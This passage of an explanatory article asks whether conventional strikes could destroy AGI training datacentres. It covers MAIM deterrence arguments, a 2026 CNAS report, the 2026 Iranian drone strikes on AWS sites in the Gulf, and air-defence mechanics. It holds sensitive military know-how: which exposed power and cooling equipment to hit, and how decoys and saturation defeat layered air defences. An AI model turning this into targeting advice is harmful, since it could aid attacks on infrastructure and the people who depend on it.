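# Could conventional strikes destroy a rival state's AGI datacentres?

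## What would it mean to destroy an AGI datacentre, and who says it can be done?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Experts disagree about whether it can be built, and when. Since 2023, several writers on AI and security have argued that a state could stop a rival from building AGI by attacking the datacentres where the rival trains its models. Such an attack could be conventional, meaning that it would use non-nuclear bombs, missiles or drones. There is no agreement on whether a conventional strike could succeed against a country with strong air defences, or against a site under concrete and rock. Some of these writers consider an American strike on China, and others a Chinese strike on the United States.

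An AI datacentre is a building, or more often a campus, that holds thousands of specialised chips and the equipment that keeps them running. This equipment includes transformers that bring in electricity, cables that link the chips, and pumps and fans that carry away heat. The word "compute" covers both the chips and the calculations they can perform. Developers need compute to train models and to run them. Training is the long calculation that produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer can store as files and copy. Developers can divide the work of running a finished model among many sites without much trouble.

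Training is harder to divide. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once and have to exchange results continually, so developers put them close together on fast links, beside a power supply large enough for all of them. This is the engineering reason the most advanced ("frontier") training happens at a few very large sites. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise wrote that the current path to advanced AI depends on amassing specialised chips in massive datacentres (CNAS, 2025). Without this concentration, bombing an AI project would make little sense, because there would be no particular site to target.

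### What "destroy" can mean

People who say that a state could destroy a rival's datacentre may be making any of four claims.

1. The weapons arrive. Enough of them get past the defender's fighters, missile batteries and jamming to hit the site.
2. The site stops. The attack leaves the datacentre unable to work, for instance because it has no electricity. This is a functional kill, and everything inside may survive it.
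3. The attack wrecks the chips, together with the building around them. This is structural destruction.
4. The project loses time. The rival needs materially longer to reach AGI than it would have needed without the attack.

A strike on a datacentre can succeed in one sense and fail in another. A missile can hit the site but stop little of its work. An attack can shut the site down without damaging any chips, and a state that loses a whole campus can carry on at another.

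Suppose a campus has ten halls with 10,000 chips in each, all on one power supply. To destroy all 100,000 chips, an attacker would have to hit at least ten aim points, the individual spots a weapon must hit, and more if one warhead cannot ruin a whole hall. Cutting power to the campus would idle every chip but destroy none, while flattening three halls would destroy 30,000 chips and leave 70,000 that could keep working as long as the power held. Which attack would delay the project longer depends on how fast the owner can restore power, buy chips or move the work, and photographs of the damage would not show that.

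### From enforcing a ban to deterring a rival

The best-known early call for such strikes came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he urged governments to ban large training runs everywhere and to be ready to bomb a datacentre that defied the ban, even at the risk of war. He wanted to stop everyone from building dangerous systems, not to keep one country ahead of another. His argument concerned political will, and he did not discuss how the aircraft would reach their targets.

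Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presented the idea as a theory of deterrence. The paper concerns systems beyond AGI, which it calls superintelligence and defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has its survival at stake, because the rival may gain overwhelming military power if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The watching state will therefore sabotage the project before completion, and any government that understands this will expect a bid for dominance to fail. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured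 destruction of the nuclear age. As a precedent for the impulse, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Hendrycks, one of the three, later acknowledged that the nuclear parallel is loose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens pre-emptive sabotage of a project that looks dangerous, even if no one has attacked.

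Hendrycks and colleagues set out the forms of sabotage as a ladder, from the mildest to the most violent:

1. Espionage against a developer's communications, staff devices and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as the theft of model weights, quiet interference with training runs, or cyberattacks that make chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on datacentres or the power plants that feed them, and the deletion of code.
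4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical ones, on datacentres or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities: a large-scale attack on many datacentres, or threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Bombs come late on this ladder, and the three consider them "likely unnecessary" because they expect espionage and cyberattack to be enough. The ladder counts an attack on a power plant as a kinetic attack, so a functional kill would count as success. It places an attack on many datacentres under broader hostilities, one step above an ordinary kinetic attack. If a rival spread its compute over enough sites, the strike that could stop it would therefore no longer be limited, even by MAIM's own scheme.

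Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large datacentres far from cities, so that a strike would not kill residents, and to reach understandings not to fortify them. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other. Datacentres are exposed today because of how companies build them, and the proponents of MAIM would like governments to keep them exposed.

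### The CNAS report and its headlines

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, brought AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, to the front of the discussion. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program and served on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president. Hendrycks and Khoja call "AGI" a vacuous threshold for a threat of sabotage. They would rather tie the threat to a specific activity, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help.

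In CNAS's report, Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. He does not share the premise that makes MAIM urgent, because he thinks neither country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance from AGI. It would have to convert the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. He also doubts that China is single-minded about AGI, and describes its approach as a messy and still-developing mix. None of his nine recommendations calls for a strike. The one that bears on military action is for the government to run a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. He also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

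In the body of the report, Stokes considers what a "laggard state" could do about a leader, beginning with infiltration and cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him on the last resort, kinetic attack, which would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". His most direct statement on feasibility, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report with more of the passage, Stokes bases the option on AI systems' dependence on compute in physical buildings, and adds that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. It is hard to dispute that data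 centres can be bombed, but that does not establish how many weapons would reach their targets or what the project would lose. Stokes left those questions open, writing that government agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war.

He went a little further at an online event on 3 September, saying that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared the task to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned how nuclear weapons worked and used the science to work out policy. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took the remark as an admission that he had sought to influence policy from the start.

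By then the press had made Stokes's message sound stronger than it was. The headline on Wilkins's article said he wanted the United States to "consider" strikes, but TechRadar wrote that he was calling on it to bomb. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented one author's analysis of options as a proposal from the whole institution. Wilkins, TechRadar and Dir.bg also wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, though he had only assumed it for the sake of argument. A reader who knew the report only through these accounts would think that an American think tank had judged a strike on China wise and practicable, when Stokes had asked for an exercise in which officials could find out whether it was.

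### Who thinks it would work

Nobody in the dispute denies that a state can hit an ordinary commercial datacentre, as Iran did in the Gulf in March 2026. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists kinetic threats, power disruptions and cyberattacks as the most acute threats to AI datacentres, and calls for $2 billion in cyber and physical defences by 2030. The disagreement is over what happens once a government expects an attack and prepares for it.

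Hendrycks and colleagues think that preparation would not help much. They hold that no one can currently defend an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. The obvious response is to build underground, which they judge ruinous. Construction could take three to five times as long as a standard build, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would struggle to add chips later. Rivals could sabotage the works during the extra years, and insiders and hackers would still be a danger once the datacentre was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that frontier datacentres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily as protection from conventional attack. They add that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them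 for months or years, which would slow any replacement.

The main published reply is *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Most of it concerns deterrence and would hold even if every bomb hit its target. For example, they argue that AI development has no clear red lines and that states may not recognise a decisive advance. They argue more briefly that the victim of a physical attack could rebuild a destroyed datacentre or move the training to another, and that a sufficiently motivated military project could put hardened datacentres underground or in other places that are hard to strike. They add that developers are learning to train models across several locations, which would make each one matter less, and that fear of escalation might keep the attacker from trying. They assume for simplicity that China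 is the attacker and the United States leads in AI, but say that much of the logic would still apply if the roles changed.

The two sides mostly address different meanings of "destroy" among the four, so they disagree less directly than their titles suggest. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue mainly that weapons can reach the site and ruin it, while Wildeford and Delaney argue mainly that the project would survive the loss of the site. Both could be right. They do disagree directly about burial, though both hedge. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the sites cannot "easily" go underground and limit their claim about defences to the near term, while Wildeford and Delaney say only that a determined state could potentially bury them. They differ here over how much time and money a frightened government would spend. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a rival did spend it, hardening would drain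 resources from research and confirm the rival's hostile intentions. That is a reason to think the threat is useful, but it does not make the bunker any easier to break.

The number of targets is another reason for doubt. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which need enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces. AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which the speaker says exist in dozens of facilities around the world, with more every year. That figure is only a rough guide here, because it covers the ingredients of AI in general and combines all countries. A planner would want to know how many sites in one country could host a frontier training run, and how many more could take over if those were destroyed.

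Air defence gets the least attention in this exchange, although it is the first thing a strike on China would meet. An integrated air defence system links radars, command posts, missile batteries and fighters to stop most of an attacker's weapons from arriving. Hendrycks and colleagues address it only in their clause about hypersonic missiles. Even if they are right about one missile and one building, an attacker would still need enough such missiles for every aim point at every site that matters, or a way to get slower and cheaper weapons through.

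## What happens to an unprotected datacentre when it is hit?

The easiest target is an ordinary commercial datacentre above ground, which resembles a large warehouse and has a known address. Its fences, cameras and guards are meant to stop spies and saboteurs on foot, as Fortune (2026) noted after the Iranian attacks in the Gulf, and they offer no protection against a drone.

### What the building depends on

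The chips sit in servers, which are held in tall metal cabinets called racks. A standard AI rack holds four servers with 32 chips in total, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, which summarises a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. At that density, the previous section's imaginary campus of 100,000 chips would fill about 3,100 racks.

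Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers step it down to a level the equipment can use. If the grid fails, batteries power the datacentre for a few minutes while diesel generators start. An AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, according to an article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

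Nearly all the power a datacentre uses turns into heat. Any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Pumps push coolant past the chips, and the coolant carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. If the pumps or chillers stop, the chips overheat within minutes and shut down, even if the power is still on.

The network of switches and fibre inside the building is just as necessary. If the switches fail during training, the chips still have power and cooling but cannot get the results they need from each other. Training depends less on the cables linking the campus to the outside world, because the training data is usually already on site.

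Owners install spare generators, pumps and links to cope with accidents, which seldom knock out the main equipment and the spares together. An attack could hit both, and much of this equipment stands in the open. Fortune lists cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines among the exposed parts that an attacker could disable without touching the server halls. It quotes Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that losing some of the chillers can take a datacentre fully offline. Shutting down a datacentre is therefore much easier than destroying its structure.

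### What the owner has to replace

After a functional kill, the owner has to restore the equipment that supplied the chips with power and cooling. Pumps, cables and small generators are common industrial goods. Large transformers take longer to replace because manufacturers build each one to order. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, found in mid-2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for a power transformer, and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid.

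If a strike destroys the building, the owner must also replace the chips and racks inside it. The wait for chips changes quickly with the market. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated the wait for Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, at eight to eleven months in late 2023 and three to four months by February 2024. These figures are too old to predict the wait for an order placed today.

A government in a hurry would probably find a hall full of chips harder to replace than a transformer, even though the published wait for a transformer is longer. It could take a transformer from a less important site, bring in mobile generators, or order a manufacturer to serve it first. It could not improvise frontier chips, which only a few firms can make, and a country under export controls might be unable to buy them at any price. The published wait for a transformer is therefore closer to the longest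 plausible delay than to the likely one, whereas the delay for chips could be much longer than the normal wait.

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

Until March 2026, predictions of what a strike would do to a datacentre rested mostly on engineering judgement. In late February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. The retaliation also hit datacentres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure. It identifies the weapons used in the UAE as Shaheds, cheap one-way drones with a much smaller warhead than a heavy aircraft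 bomb. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, to impose costs on American companies and their Gulf partners and to disrupt daily life.

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more datacentres, separate enough from the other zones that an ordinary fire or power cut should affect only one zone. The UAE region has three zones.

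AWS (2026) reported in its public log of the UAE outage that "objects" struck a datacentre in one zone at about 4:30 pm Gulf time on 1 March, causing sparks and fire. (RUSI places the strikes before sunrise, which fits the Pacific time in AWS's log but not Gulf time.) The fire brigade cut the power, including the generators, while it fought the fire. AWS expected to need several hours to restore the zone. Most services moved their traffic to the other two zones, and the storage service S3, which AWS designed to survive the loss of a whole zone, kept working normally.

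Timestamps in *Increased Error Rates* (2026), the outage tracker IsDown's copy of the AWS updates, show that a second zone lost power the next morning. The storage service S3 could not work properly with two zones down. Customers could no longer start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, although those already running in the third zone kept working. The outage disrupted services at businesses including banks and payment platforms. AWS now estimated that recovery would take "at least a day".

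Later on 2 March AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities, and that another had damaged a Bahrain facility by landing nearby. It listed structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech news report, gives more detail from an internal AWS document that Business Insider had obtained. One UAE building took a direct hit and had significant structural damage. Fourteen racks were out of action, five more were affected, water had got in and the cooling had failed. A second building suffered an indirect hit and a small fire, which does not quite match AWS's public statement of two direct strikes.

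AWS restored some functions by changing software so that they no longer relied on the damaged buildings, but others had to wait for physical repairs. From 3 March it sent detailed updates only to affected customers, so the public log does not give the date each service returned. *Major Service Disruption* (2026) fills some of the gap. It was published by Securiti, a software company that used the UAE region, and reposts what AWS told the company.

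| Service or site | When it failed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Web console for managing AWS services | 2 March | Partly back the same day; working on 3 March, with errors on some pages |
| S3 file storage | 2 March | Customers could save and retrieve new files from 3 March; access to many older files depended on repairs |
| DynamoDB database | 2 March | No meaningful improvement early on 3 March; partial progress by 6 March |
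| Lambda (runs customers' code) and SQS (passes messages) | By 2 March | Recovering by 6 March |
| First UAE zone | 1 March | On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data and resources held only there |
| Second UAE zone | 2 March | Not fully recovered on 17 March; AWS was still working on it in September |
| Third UAE zone | Kept running in March, with side effects | Among the affected zones that AWS was still recovering in September |
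| First Bahrain zone | 2 March | Region still partly usable until April |
| Whole Bahrain region | April | On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data and resources held only there; next update due in early 2027 |

By 30 April AWS was saying that its whole UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, and it expected repairs to take several months. In mid-November AWS still listed nearly all UAE services on its dashboard under the most severe status.

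The Bahrain region had less damage at first but ended up worse off. IsDown (2026) reproduces AWS updates from 2 March that describe a power failure in a single zone. Accounts differ on whether a drone landed nearby or debris fell from one that defences had shot down. If it was debris, even a successful interception can damage a site. According to Centrum.cz, drone activity disrupted the region again on 24 March, and fire broke out at a facility linked to AWS on 1 April. A second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. MongoDB, a database company, told customers in a status notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that they could not move their Bahrain workloads elsewhere or restore them from backup through its service. The outage was still under way on 3 September.

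Iran's Revolutionary Guards widened their threats in late March by publishing a list of 18 companies as potential targets, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The list included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, as well as firms better known for defence work, such as Boeing and Palantir. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle datacentre in Dubai. In Vogt and Kollars's account this attack came before the list, though EnterpriseAM's date suggests the list may have come first. Vogt and Kollars do not say what hit the Oracle site, which services failed or when they returned, so the case confirms that the danger spread beyond Amazon but adds little about how a datacentre recovers.

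### Destroyed or only disrupted?

AWS's announcements of 15 September amounted to an admission of permanent data loss, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The first accounts had made the damage sound temporary. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 March that the disruption was localised and limited, and that recovery work in the UAE was making progress. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, argued that Iran had failed to cause lasting disruption because cloud companies spread work across many buildings. That was a fair description of the first day, when one zone was down and S3 kept running, but it looked much weaker after the September announcements.

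Other accounts overstate the confirmed damage. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain datacentre some months after the war began, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed". The Revolutionary Guards also claimed a strike on an Amazon building in Bahrain, where a ministry reported a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) says that several sites cannot be restarted. AWS itself says only that it cannot restore access to "the resources and data hosted exclusively" in one UAE zone and in the Bahrain region. It does not say that the buildings were destroyed, or how many servers fire and water ruined.

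The evidence supports much more than disruption but less than total destruction. Iran's strikes put one UAE zone and the whole Bahrain region out of use for more than six months, and customers permanently lost any data they had kept only there. But there is no public evidence that the strikes flattened the sites or wrecked most of the equipment inside, and the one detailed count, of 19 racks in one building, points to limited direct damage. AWS says it is replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE, which suggests it has written off at least some of it.

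It is also unclear how much of the delay came from the drone damage itself. Repair crews were working in a war zone, and Centrum.cz adds that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route into the Gulf, made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. The same damage might have taken far less time to repair in peacetime. AWS also had less reason to hurry than a government would, since it could serve its customers from other countries.

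The case blurs the distinction between a functional kill and structural destruction. A small warhead started a fire, the fire brigade responded by cutting the power, and water reached parts of the building that the explosion had not. An attack meant only to stop a datacentre can therefore also ruin some of what is inside, and the attacker cannot be sure how much.

### From cloud sites to a training cluster

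No state is known to have struck a large AI training cluster. Iran threatened a $30 billion datacentre in the UAE, part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, but did not strike it. The Gulf evidence therefore comes from ordinary cloud sites, which are more vulnerable than a training cluster in some ways and less vulnerable in others.

Cloud work is easy to move. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. Most AWS customers in Bahrain had also left before the region failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. They could leave because their work consisted of many separate jobs that ordinary servers elsewhere could run. But a frontier training run needs all its linked chips at once, and an older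 datacentre could not house them until its power and cooling were rebuilt. The developer could therefore move the run only if it already had a second suitable cluster.

A training run is easier to save than the machines. Because hardware often fails, developers regularly store a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other numbers they need to continue training. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, but still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. A developer that copied a checkpoint to another site every hour would lose about an hour of progress if a missile destroyed the first site. If it kept every copy on the same campus, it could lose the whole run, much as some AWS customers lost their only data. Copying the files elsewhere costs little, so a developer that expected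 an attack would almost certainly do it.

The developer would still lack the compute to finish the run. Suppose a run on 100,000 chips has 30 days left when a strike destroys the campus, and the developer can move it to a cluster with 25,000 of the same chips. The remaining work would take four times as long, or 120 days, so the strike would delay the run by about 90 days plus the time needed to set up the new cluster. With no second cluster, the delay would depend on how soon the owner could repair the site or buy new chips.

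The damage a strike does also depends on the size of the site. If the 19 affected racks in the UAE had been AI cabinets with 32 chips each, they would have held 608 chips, about 0.6 per cent of a 100,000-chip campus. To destroy most of the chips on such a campus directly, an attacker would need far more weapons, or much larger ones, than Iran used on that building. An attacker would need fewer weapons to hit power or cooling equipment shared by many halls, but the owner could then try to repair it or move the surviving chips to another building.

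A government racing to build AGI would probably repair its site faster than AWS did, and would accept more danger to its crews. The attacker could respond by striking again. AWS's Bahrain region lost one zone in March but remained partly usable until a second failed in April, before AWS had repaired the first. An attacker that relied on a functional kill would have to be ready to strike repeatedly, and to keep watching the site to know when to strike again.

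## How does an integrated air defence system protect a site?

A state that has to strike a datacentre more than once must get through its rival's air defences each time. An ordinary commercial datacentre has no missile batteries of its own, so it depends on the national network. Air & Space Forces Magazine divides the work of such a network into air surveillance (detecting and tracking objects in the air), battle management (deciding how to respond) and weapons control (directing the missiles, guns and fighters).

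### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead, is flying towards a datacentre at 850 km/h, or about 14 km a minute. The defender has to complete six steps to stop it.

1. Detection. A radar transmits radio pulses and picks up an echo from the missile. At first the operators may be unable to tell it from clutter, meaning echoes from hills, birds or rain.
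2. Tracking. Computers join successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and heading. The track stays anonymous, as the Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, explains, until the system identifies it as friend, foe or unknown. The system must also match tracks from different radars, so that one missile does not appear as three.
3. Assignment. A command post chooses which battery or fighter will engage the missile.
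4. Launch. The battery fires one or more interceptors, and a precise fire-control radar supplies course corrections.
5. Interception. Near the target, the interceptor usually homes in with its own sensor, then explodes close by or collides.
6. Assessment. The operators check whether the target has broken up. If it is still flying and there is time, they fire again.

Finding the target is the first step and can be the hardest. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a guide to countering drones from the military publisher The Lightning Press, notes that ground-based sensors are less reliable at finding smaller and lower-flying drones. Flying low delays detection because most radars need a straight line to the target, and the Earth's curve blocks it. A radar on a 20-metre mast has a line of sight to a missile flying at 50 metres only once the missile is within about 48 km, a distance it covers in under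 three and a half minutes. An early-warning aircraft (a plane that carries a large radar) at 9,000 metres has a line of sight to the same missile from about 420 km, which gives the defenders half an hour. These distances are geometric limits, and hills or a weak radar would shorten them.

If the crew needs a minute to identify the missile and fire, the missile will be 34 km away by then. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second would meet it about 27 km out, half a minute later. If the interceptor missed, the crew would have time for a second attempt and probably a third. An alert battery could therefore manage one cruise missile, but if 30 arrived together, the crew could not make three attempts at each.

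### Why links and layers matter

Linking batteries stops them from wasting shots. Suppose 20 missiles approach two batteries, each of which can engage ten and destroys 70 per cent of those it engages. If the batteries work alone and both choose the nearest ten, they destroy about nine, and about 11 get through. If a command post divides the targets between them, they destroy 14 with the same number of interceptors, and six get through.

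Links also let crews share what their sensors detect. A battery behind a hill can use tracking data from a friendly aircraft overhead to prepare to fire, and with suitable equipment can launch before its own radar detects the target. If an attacker destroys one radar, nearby radars can cover part of the gap. But the batteries then depend on the network. A false track can spread to all of them, and an attacker that cuts the links forces them to operate separately.

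Defenders also arrange their weapons in layers. Fighters can meet bombers hundreds of kilometres out, before the bombers release their weapons. Long-range surface-to-air missiles reach from about 100 km to several hundred, medium-range missiles reach tens of kilometres, and short-range missiles and guns defend the last 10 or 20 km around a site (point defence). The zones overlap, so a weapon that survives one layer flies into the next. According to a US Army air defence manual hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, this depth is meant to give the defender several opportunities to defeat a threat. The manual's definition of depth also includes having enough resources to keep fighting.

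Published ranges usually assume a target at high altitude. A battery with a 100 km range that relies on its own mast-mounted radar can reach less than half that distance against a missile flying at an altitude of 50 metres. The long-range and medium-range layers may then cover almost the same area.

### Saturation

Each layer can engage only so many weapons at once. A simplified defence might have three layers, each able to engage 20 weapons and destroy 70 per cent of them. In a raid of 30, the first layer engages 20 and destroys 14 on average, leaving 16. The second engages all 16 and leaves 4.8, and the third leaves about 1.4. In a raid of 100, each layer engages its maximum of 20 and destroys 14, so 58 get through.

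| Weapons in the raid | Average number that get through | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 30 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 48 | 6 | 13% |
| 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 100 | 58 | 58% |

When a raid exceeds 48 weapons, the defence has no spare capacity in any layer. It destroys 42 weapons however many arrive, so every extra weapon gets through. If an attacker doubles its raid from 30 weapons to 60, more than 12 times as many get through.

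Real raids differ from the toy model in ways that mostly help the attacker. Decoys are the clearest example. When 50 real missiles arrive alone, eight get through. If 50 convincing decoys fly with them, the defence wastes half its shots on them, and about 29 real missiles get through.

A second raid may meet little resistance if it arrives before crews have reloaded. Suppose one interceptor has a 45 per cent chance of destroying its target. A crew that wants a 70 per cent chance has to fire two, so the three full layers use 120 interceptors in one raid.

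The toy model also treats the layers as independent, though they may share a radar. If losing that radar halved the number of weapons each layer could engage, nine of 30 weapons would get through. If the weapons flew too low for the outer layer to fire at them, about five would. Weapons also differ, and those that survive the first layer are likely to be the faster or stealthier ones, so the second layer would probably stop fewer than 70 per cent of those it engaged. The model also omits jamming, which helps the defender because a weapon that gets through may still miss if its navigation has been disrupted.

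### Opening a gap, and closing it

An attacker can send more weapons or try to make the defence less effective. Stealth reduces an aircraft's radar echo. The distance at which a radar can detect an object varies with the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves. A radar that detects an ordinary aircraft at 400 km would therefore detect one with a ten-thousandth of the cross-section at 40 km. Jamming hides the echo in noise or creates false echoes. Aircraft with stand-off weapons can launch them and turn back before coming within range of most batteries, but the weapons still have to fly through the defences.

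The attacker can also attack the defence system itself. Some missiles home in on a radar's transmissions, and others can hit command posts and communication links at known positions. These attacks, along with jamming and deception, are called suppression of air defences. Suppression can work without destroying anything. If a crew switches off its radar to avoid a homing missile, the crew cannot use that radar to guide interceptors while the strike aircraft fly past.

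Defenders can counter each of these methods. They mount radars and launchers on trucks and move them after they have transmitted or fired, so a day-old satellite image is of little use. They keep some radars silent until the target is close, and track it with other sensors until then. Stealth shaping works best against the short wavelengths that fire-control radars use, so defenders add long-wavelength radars, which can often detect a stealth aircraft but locate it less precisely. They also use passive sensors, which transmit nothing. Several receivers together can locate an aircraft from its radio and radar emissions, and infrared sensors can detect its heat.

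Neither side wins this contest permanently, but they have different tasks. The attacker only has to open one route through the national system for long enough to reach the site, and perhaps open it again some weeks later. The defender can hide and move its batteries but cannot move the datacentre, so both sides know where the target is.

### What China has

The 2023 edition of the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* described a robust and redundant air defence system over China's land and out to 300 nautical miles (556 km) from the coast, with point defences mainly for strategic targets. The 2025 edition, published under the department's newer name, the Department of War, is the most recent official American account. It is less useful for the overall shape of the system because it concentrates on new developments and gives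 little general background, as Erickson (2025) points out in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*.

The main long-range missiles are the Chinese HQ-9 and the Russian S-300 and S-400. The U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Counterair* names the HQ-9 and S-400 among the systems that make it harder for American forces to control the air. The HQ-22 has a shorter range. Its export version, which Serbia fielded in 2024, can engage aircraft, cruise missiles and drones at up to 100 km, according to the Department of War. The HQ-16, with a range of tens of kilometres, and the short-range HQ-17 cover the area closer to the site. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, lists several hundred long-range launchers in recent editions of its *Military Balance*. A launcher typically carries four missiles.

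Two newer systems are meant to intercept ballistic missiles. The Department of War says the HQ-19 also has a "potential" ability to intercept hypersonic glide vehicles, one type of hypersonic missile, but cites no test. If the HQ-19 can do this, it would weaken the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that no one can currently stop such weapons. The larger HQ-29 appeared at a parade in September 2025. China Daily, a state newspaper, calls it a likely interceptor for targets outside the atmosphere, so it would not protect against cruise missiles.

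The 2023 edition counted more than 3,150 aircraft in China's air force and naval aviation, excluding trainers and drones. About 2,400 of them were combat aircraft. The total covers every mission, so many of the aircraft would be busy elsewhere in a war. The Department of War singles out two fighters, the J-16 and the stealthy J-20, which it expects to challenge American and allied forces. The navy has handed many land-based aircraft, including about 300 fighters, to the air force. Mei and Blasko (2025), in *A Changing World, a Constant Priority*, explain that this transfer is meant to improve command of the national air defence network and its ground radars.

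China has several ways to find an incoming raid. The KJ-500 early-warning aircraft is in service, and a larger one, the KJ-3000, first flew in 2024. Over-the-horizon radars, which bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere, can probably detect aircraft far out over the western Pacific, between the first and second island chains. Janes, a defence intelligence company, describes many of the newest Chinese radars, including the YLC-2E and the 780, as long-range and anti-stealth. China has also built counter-stealth radars on Hainan and on two outposts in the South China Sea.

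The links look hard to cut. The Department of War describes a vast network of dedicated military fibre-optic cable across the mainland, which an attacker cannot jam from the air as it might jam a radio. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, likewise judges China's command and surveillance architecture to be redundant and resilient (*China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities*, 2024). China also has jammers and spoofers that can interfere with satellite navigation, which many American weapons use, and these could make a weapon miss. It is probably developing others against radar-imaging satellites, and those could make it harder to watch a site after a strike.

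### The coast and the interior

Public maps of China's defences focus on the coast. War on the Rocks notes that the missile coverage in the 2025 report is over the Taiwan Strait. China also has forces in the interior, where the Department of War lists three air force "bases", which are regional commands, in the western theatre, compared with two each in the eastern and southern ones. But ground-based defences could not cover all of a country the size of China against low-flying weapons. A radar with a line of sight of 48 km covers about 7,200 square kilometres, so China would need more than 1,300 of them even with no overlap. It is more likely to rely on aircraft for wide coverage and put batteries around the places it values most, which could include a datacentre that Chinese leaders considered vital to AGI.

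Distance also protects an inland site. The table uses three invented sites and a launch point 600 km off the coast. It assumes a straight route and speeds of 850 km/h for a cruise missile and 6,000 km/h for a hypersonic missile.

| Distance inland | Distance from launch point | Cruise missile's time over land | Hypersonic missile's time over land |
|---|---|---|---|
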